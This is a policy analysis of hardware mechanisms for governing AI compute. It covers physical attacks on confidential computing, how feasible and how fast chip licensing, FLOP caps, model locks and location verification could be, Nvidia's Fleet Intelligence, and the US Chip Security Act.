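In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed *TEE.fail*, a physical attack on the connection between a server's main processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from the latest confidential computing systems of both Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, the equipment is made from ordinary electronic parts and costs under $1,000. Two other attacks disclosed shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only with an older type of memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists both TEE.fail and Battering RAM as papers at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

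Nvidia's GPUs are affected indirectly, because their confidential computing relies on a protected environment on the server's main processor. SC Media reports that keys stolen from that environment could be enough to breach the GPU's protection too. Newer GPUs still have this dependence. In the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, an outside party has to trust signed statements from both Intel's processor and the GPU.

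Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explained that the company's technology does not cover physical attacks. Researchers building on these systems also exclude such attacks. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a design for proving facts about AI models on Intel processors and H100s, does not cover attacks on the memory connection or swapped GPUs.

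That exception is reasonable for a cloud customer, whose provider has guards and a reputation to protect, but not for governance, where the owner may be the attacker. Even if each of the reference run's 400 servers needed its own attack device, the parts would cost less than $400,000, or about 0.25% of the hardware's price, though skilled labor would cost more.

The attacks show that confidential computing can't support a model lock or a trustworthy training record when the owner is hostile. They are much weaker evidence against firmware licenses, which depend on the GPU's own secure boot. University researchers carried out the attacks with cheap equipment, so an attacker would not need the resources of a state.

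### How long better protection would take

CNAS proposed developing the hardware in stages, starting with firmware updates, then making chips tamper-evident and finally tamper-proof. Its estimate of 18 months to four years was for adequate hardware security. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting article written around early 2026, gives longer times from CNAS's comparison of threat models:

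| Protection | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware using existing security features | Months | CNAS, as the forecasting article reads it |
| Tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centers | 1–3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Adequate hardware security | 18 months to 4 years | CNAS |
| Fully tamper-proof chips | 4–8 years | CNAS, as the forecasting article reads it |

The two longer CNAS ranges overlap only at four years. They may refer to different goals, since a chip that inspectors check in person needs less protection than one that must resist tampering in a state's laboratory without inspections. CNAS expected leading chip companies to do most of the work, but *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* notes that these companies have not led the development of tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware.

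According to the article, the startup Tamper Sec is developing physical defenses that data centers could add to existing servers, and another startup, Earendil, is working on hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. Little public information is available about how secure either product is. The article takes about a year off CNAS's longest estimate to allow for progress since 2024, but calls this adjustment very uncertain. Even one year seems generous without published test results. The article also reports that flexHEG development had stalled, with no active projects, despite about $4 million in grants and an early prototype that was successfully demonstrated in November 2024.

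### The five mechanisms against the three attackers

Nobody has tested any of the five mechanisms against all three kinds of attacker. Based on the designs and the attacks so far, these are the strongest attackers that each version might plausibly stop:

| Mechanism | Existing chips, without an enclosure | Existing chips, in an added enclosure | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Companies | Smugglers | Smugglers; would delay a state |
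| Fixed sets | Companies, if inspectors watch the cables | Companies, perhaps smugglers | Smugglers |
| FLOP caps | Only cooperative owners | Companies, perhaps smugglers | Smugglers |
| Model locking | Companies that don't attack the hardware | Companies, perhaps smugglers | Smugglers |
| FlexHEGs | Companies | Smugglers, for rules that take many break-ins to defeat | Smugglers; states only with inspections |

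The entries for added enclosures assume that the enclosures work as planned and disable the chip after a break-in. A seal that only leaves evidence would not stop a smuggler whose chips nobody inspects. The number of enclosures an attacker must open also depends on their size. If each one held a whole rack, opening 45 would free enough chips for the reference run.

Licensing withstands tampering best because an attacker has to defeat it on so many chips. Firmware licensing still has a single weak point on each chip, as Petrie acknowledges, and physical attacks can make some devices accept unsigned firmware. The thousands of security blocks that Petrie proposes for each chip would remove that weak point. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leaves enough room for defenses against voltage faults and side channels. But most of the blocks hold no secret that could leak through a side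 channel, and making every block five times larger would still take only 2.5% of an H100's transistors. Designing and testing those defenses is probably harder than finding space for them.

FLOP caps and model locks look weaker than the "High" ratings that Al Ramiah and colleagues gave them. On a flexHEG they would have the same enclosure as a license, but an attacker might need to open only one enclosure to defeat them. Designers could reduce the damage by giving different groups of chips different keys and revoking the keys of any chip that stopped responding. That would help a cap more than a lock, since revoking a key doesn't erase a copied model.

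### Whether inspections can make up for weaker hardware

Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and makes a state's tampering leave traces that inspectors can find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check nuclear facilities for signs of cheating but can't physically prevent it.

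FlexHEGs began with a much stricter aim. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) called it essential that nobody have any technically viable way around the checks, even through highly sophisticated physical tampering. Such chips would need no inspections, an advantage because states may not want a rival's inspectors in their data centers. Petrie and Aarne's later study accepts tamper evidence for chips that only verify claims. Chips that enforce rules would still need to disable themselves if tampered with, because a state that openly breaks a treaty doesn't care what evidence it leaves.

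Ansari's standard is more realistic for a state that wants to keep its violation secret. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and has altered 3,200 of them to escape licensing. If inspectors examine 300 of the state's chips at random and always recognize tampering, the chance that they miss every altered chip is less than 0.01%. The state could hide altered chips by reporting them lost, but 3,200 missing chips would raise suspicion.

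Inspectors also have to arrive before the reference run ends, and it takes only 90 days. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly signal that its enclosure is intact, so that inspectors can investigate any chip that stops signaling. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect but useful verification, but it is a poor example because it has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program after joining it.

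Hardware that a state can eventually break may still be useful against an open violation. If unlocking 3,200 chips took 640 days, other governments would have well over a year to respond. A firmware flaw shared by all the chips would remove that delay, so finding such flaws before deployment may matter more than strengthening the enclosure.

Random inspections are far less useful when an attacker needs to break only a few chips. The same sample of 300 chips would have about a 4% chance of catching any of the 13 altered chips that could link a fixed set, and a 0.3% chance of catching the single chip that could defeat a FLOP cap or a model lock. With a model lock, even finding that chip would be too late, because the weights could already be on an ordinary disk.

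## From a finished design to chips in use

Even a mechanism that no attacker can break has no effect until data centers run chips that include it. The published ratings give one research time per mechanism, but there are four periods between a design and its widespread use. First, researchers have to show that the mechanism works. Second, a manufacturer develops it into a product it can sell and support. Third, factories make the chips. Fourth, older chips without the mechanism wear out or become too slow to matter, which takes years.

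### Firmware, retrofits and new chips

The length of each period depends mostly on whether the mechanism is a firmware update, an addition to existing servers or part of a new chip:

| Period | Firmware update | Retrofit, such as an added enclosure | New chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Months, if the chip already has the security features | 1–3 years for a tamper-evident enclosure | 18 months to 4 years, including product development |
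| Product development | About six months for a location check | Fitting the enclosure to each server design | Often 2–3 years for a major change |
| Manufacture | None | Enclosures, but no new chips | A full production run |
| Replacement | None, but owners have to install the update | None, but technicians have to visit every site | About 4 years |

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years is for leading chip companies. If the chips then need another four years to spread, the total is five and a half to eight years. Eighteen months is probably realistic only for a change that fits into a design already under way, because major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

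The periods can overlap, however. CNAS points out that governments don't have to use the security features as soon as chips contain them. Manufacturers could ship the features switched off while governments negotiated the rules, so that customers began replacing older chips years earlier. The drawback is that customers would be buying the features before anyone had decided what they were for.

### How fast coverage grows

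New chips soon outweigh old ones because sales are growing so quickly. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose that the installed base, meaning all the AI chips in use, grows at the same rate, and that from some date every new chip carries the mechanism. The share of computing power covered is then

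after one year: 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5 = 60%

after two years: 1 − 1 ÷ 2.5² = 84%.

Slower growth, or manufacturers that stay outside the system, would make a large difference:

| Years since new chips began to carry the mechanism | Base grows 2.5-fold a year | Same growth, but a fifth of new capacity lacks the mechanism | Base grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% | 33% |
| 2 | 84% | 67% | 56% |
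| 3 | 94% | 75% | 70% |
| 4 | 97% | 78% | 80% |

These figures assume steady growth and a mechanism that works from the first day. They also assume that nobody retires an old chip, which makes coverage look lower than it would be. Epoch AI's estimate is for chips sold, and the total in use grows at the same rate only if sales have grown at that rate for some time. The percentages measure computing power, so the share of chips is lower. If new chips were twice as fast as old ones, 60% of the computing power would come from about 43% of the chips.

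The 84% is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the older chips still exist. They make up the other 16%, which is as much computing power as the whole world had when the mechanism was introduced. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports a CNAS estimate that smugglers took about 100,000 export-controlled GPUs into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. A mechanism built into later chips would not affect any of these GPUs. If they were all as fast as H100s, 100,000 of them could do the reference run 31 times in the same 90 days.

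The later a mechanism ships, the more computing power it leaves uncovered. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a mechanism that first ships in 18 months would leave about four times today's computing power uncovered, and one that ships in four years would leave 39 times as much. Growth may well slow before then, but this is still a good argument for releasing a firmware version early, even a weak one, because firmware can reach chips that customers already own.

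### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is comparatively easy to engineer, so it is a useful test of how quickly owners and manufacturers adopt a mechanism. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but officials have no reliable way to tell where a chip goes after its first sale. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification.

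GPS is a poor fit, since its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data center's walls. The method that researchers usually propose measures delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a key that identifies it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2.

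If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. The owner can slow the reply, but that only enlarges the area where the chip could be, and AI Frontiers notes that a suspiciously large area is a warning sign. To fake a nearby location, a smuggler would have to extract the key from inside the chip, which takes specialized tools, and use it to reply from somewhere else.

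The cost is small. Transformer cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, that the firmware update could take as little as six months and cost less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is the price of 250 AI chips at $50,000 each.

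The location check reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), which suggests using it to decide where to send inspectors. Remote video tours would be cheaper than visits, but an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the footage. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Malaysia would pass every location check, so the US Commerce Department has begun to regulate remote access separately.

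### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia had a working version by December 2025, about seven months after members of Congress first proposed to require one. TRT World reported that customers could choose to install the software, which estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. IAPS's guess of six months was therefore reasonable for the engineering, but adoption has taken longer.

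The main commercial purpose of the product, Fleet Intelligence, is to help data centers monitor their GPUs. According to Nvidia, a small open-source program on each server reads temperatures, power use, errors and settings and sends them to a cloud service. Once a day, or on request, the GPUs also sign statements about their firmware for Nvidia to check. The service is free, and the program can't change anything on the server.

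The signed statements work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. For the H100 and other Hopper chips, Fleet Intelligence offers monitoring without attestation, so a dishonest owner could fake the data more easily. Leaving out Hopper is apparently a choice about which products to support, since researchers had already demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in AI computing) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool would let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits, and Nvidia would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Smugglers may have taken roughly that many into China in 2024.

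Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to a company that ignores it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It does have some leverage, since cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

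The harder problem is that many chips pass through other companies before they reach their users. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and resell them, and that Nvidia then has little idea where they go. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* adds that Nvidia stopped shipments to one Singapore-based customer after it was not allowed to open certain boxes at a site in Malaysia. In another case, the server maker Gigabyte said it had shipped the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

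A reseller who plans to smuggle chips has no reason to install the software. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence gives no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's description of a cloud service that the company manages. The tool can help honest customers account for their chips, so that investigators have fewer missing ones to look for.

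### The Chip Security Act

A legal requirement could reach more companies than Nvidia's own policy. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and four House members, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced a companion bill six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported. The bill would also require chipmakers to report suspected diversion to the government, and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

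As of December 4, 2026, the Act was close to becoming law as part of the annual defense bill. The Senate's version already included it. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding it to the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to release that version, pass it and send it to the president. It has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the Act seems likely to become law. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them.

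Eastland writes that the Act would make the Commerce Department require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae, summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, lists site inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chips as acceptable methods. The signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, concluded in September that they are also the cheapest. But if the Commerce Department accepted sworn statements, companies could comply without changing the chips.

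The 2025 version gave 180 days for implementation. If the final text keeps that period and becomes law by the end of December, the deadline will be around the end of June 2027. That would be enough time to prepare software but not a new chip.

Chipmakers' main objection was that the technology might not work. In March 2026, the US semiconductor industry's trade association opposed mandates for mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (SIA, 2026). An earlier letter from CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have industry and NIST, the US standards agency, evaluate the options first. The CAIS Action Fund replied that the associations wouldn't allow global deployment until the technology had already been proven at that scale.

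Nvidia, an SIA member, was apparently less doubtful in private. Foster said that when he discussed the technical requirements with its representatives, they replied "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm this. The company has since made Fleet Intelligence a condition for some customers, which undercuts the claim that tracking is infeasible. The industry's concern about security is still reasonable, because nobody has shown how well the tool would resist owners who want to deceive it.

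### From reporting a location to limiting use

According to Reuters, Foster was planning a bill in 2025 that would direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act covers only tracking. If it passes, officials may learn that a chip is in the wrong country, but they will have no way to switch it off.

Foster now plans stricter legislation for 2027, which would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and require each chip to verify its license before it could connect. This is close to offline licensing, although "connect" may mean that Foster has online checks in mind. His party is due to take control of the House in January, which should help, but he has not yet introduced the bill.

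Limiting a chip's use is much harder than reporting its location, even though both rely on the same keys and signatures. Fleet Intelligence can run as an ordinary program that the owner is free to delete, because a missing report is still a clue for investigators. A license check needs firmware that the owner can't replace. It also has to be far more reliable, since a mistake can stall a training run, while a mistake in location reporting may only send an inspector on an unnecessary trip. An owner also has more to gain from breaking a limit than from breaking a tracker. According to AI Frontiers, location checks should need only a firmware update, but securely disabling chips outside an approved area may require more extensive changes.

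Nvidia's speed in adopting location checks is therefore a poor guide to how quickly licensing could follow. If Congress passed a licensing law at the end of 2027, a first version using robust firmware would be ready in mid-2028, based on Petrie's estimate of six months. By CNAS's estimate, secure new chips would arrive between mid-2029 and the end of 2031. They would need another two years to make up 84% of computing power, even if every manufacturer in the world took part.

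Location checks could still shorten the work, because their records would help a license issuer determine which chips a developer can use. Regulators would also get practice handling lost connections, replaced chips and false alarms while mistakes would still do little harm.

### Backdoors, rival suppliers and costs

Chinese officials objected to location tracking before any was in use. In summer 2025, they summoned Nvidia's representatives over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and over US plans for location tracking, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or "kill switches" and that both were bad ideas.

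Supporters of location checks reply that a delay measurement shows only roughly where a chip is, and nothing about the work it is doing. Nvidia has also published its monitoring program's code so that customers can inspect it. These are good answers to objections to tracking, but not to objections to licensing. Some supporters compare the checks to the feature that lets a stolen iPhone be disabled remotely, but the iPhone's owner decides when to use that feature.

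China's objections may matter less to Nvidia now, because the company has little business left there to lose. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026. The larger commercial risk is in countries that can buy from either the US or China. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that tracking would make these countries doubt American technology, and that Congress should give BIS more money and staff instead. The Act's supporters can't dismiss this concern, because Huizenga's draft opens by calling for AI worldwide to be built on US technology.

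The threat depends on how good the alternatives are. In 2025, Transformer judged that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers were still far behind in quality and scale, though it cited reports that China aimed to triple its production of AI chips the following year. A buyer is unlikely to accept much slower chips just to avoid a location check. A license that a foreign government could refuse to renew is a stronger reason to switch. But tracking could help sales if it persuaded the US to allow exports it would otherwise block as too risky.

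Those rival chips would also be outside the regime. If they made up a fifth of new capacity, coverage could never exceed 80%. US export controls add to the problem by giving Chinese companies a reason to design and make their own chips. A worldwide limit on training would require China to put the mechanism in those chips too, and to let others check that it had.

Nobody has settled who would pay for the harder mechanisms. Nvidia gives Fleet Intelligence away, and landmark servers are cheap, but developing secure new chips would take expensive engineers years. CNAS suggested that the US reward chipmakers with market access, for example by promising not to extend export controls to more countries if the chipmakers' products had certain security features. This incentive would cost taxpayers nothing. It is harder to offer for sales to China now that Congress is moving to tighten the controls,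 but it could still work for other countries.

Someone also has to check the reports. Avellar describes BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and doubts that the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully solve these problems. Under one proposal, independent auditors accredited by BIS would do much of the checking, but no such accreditation system exists yet.
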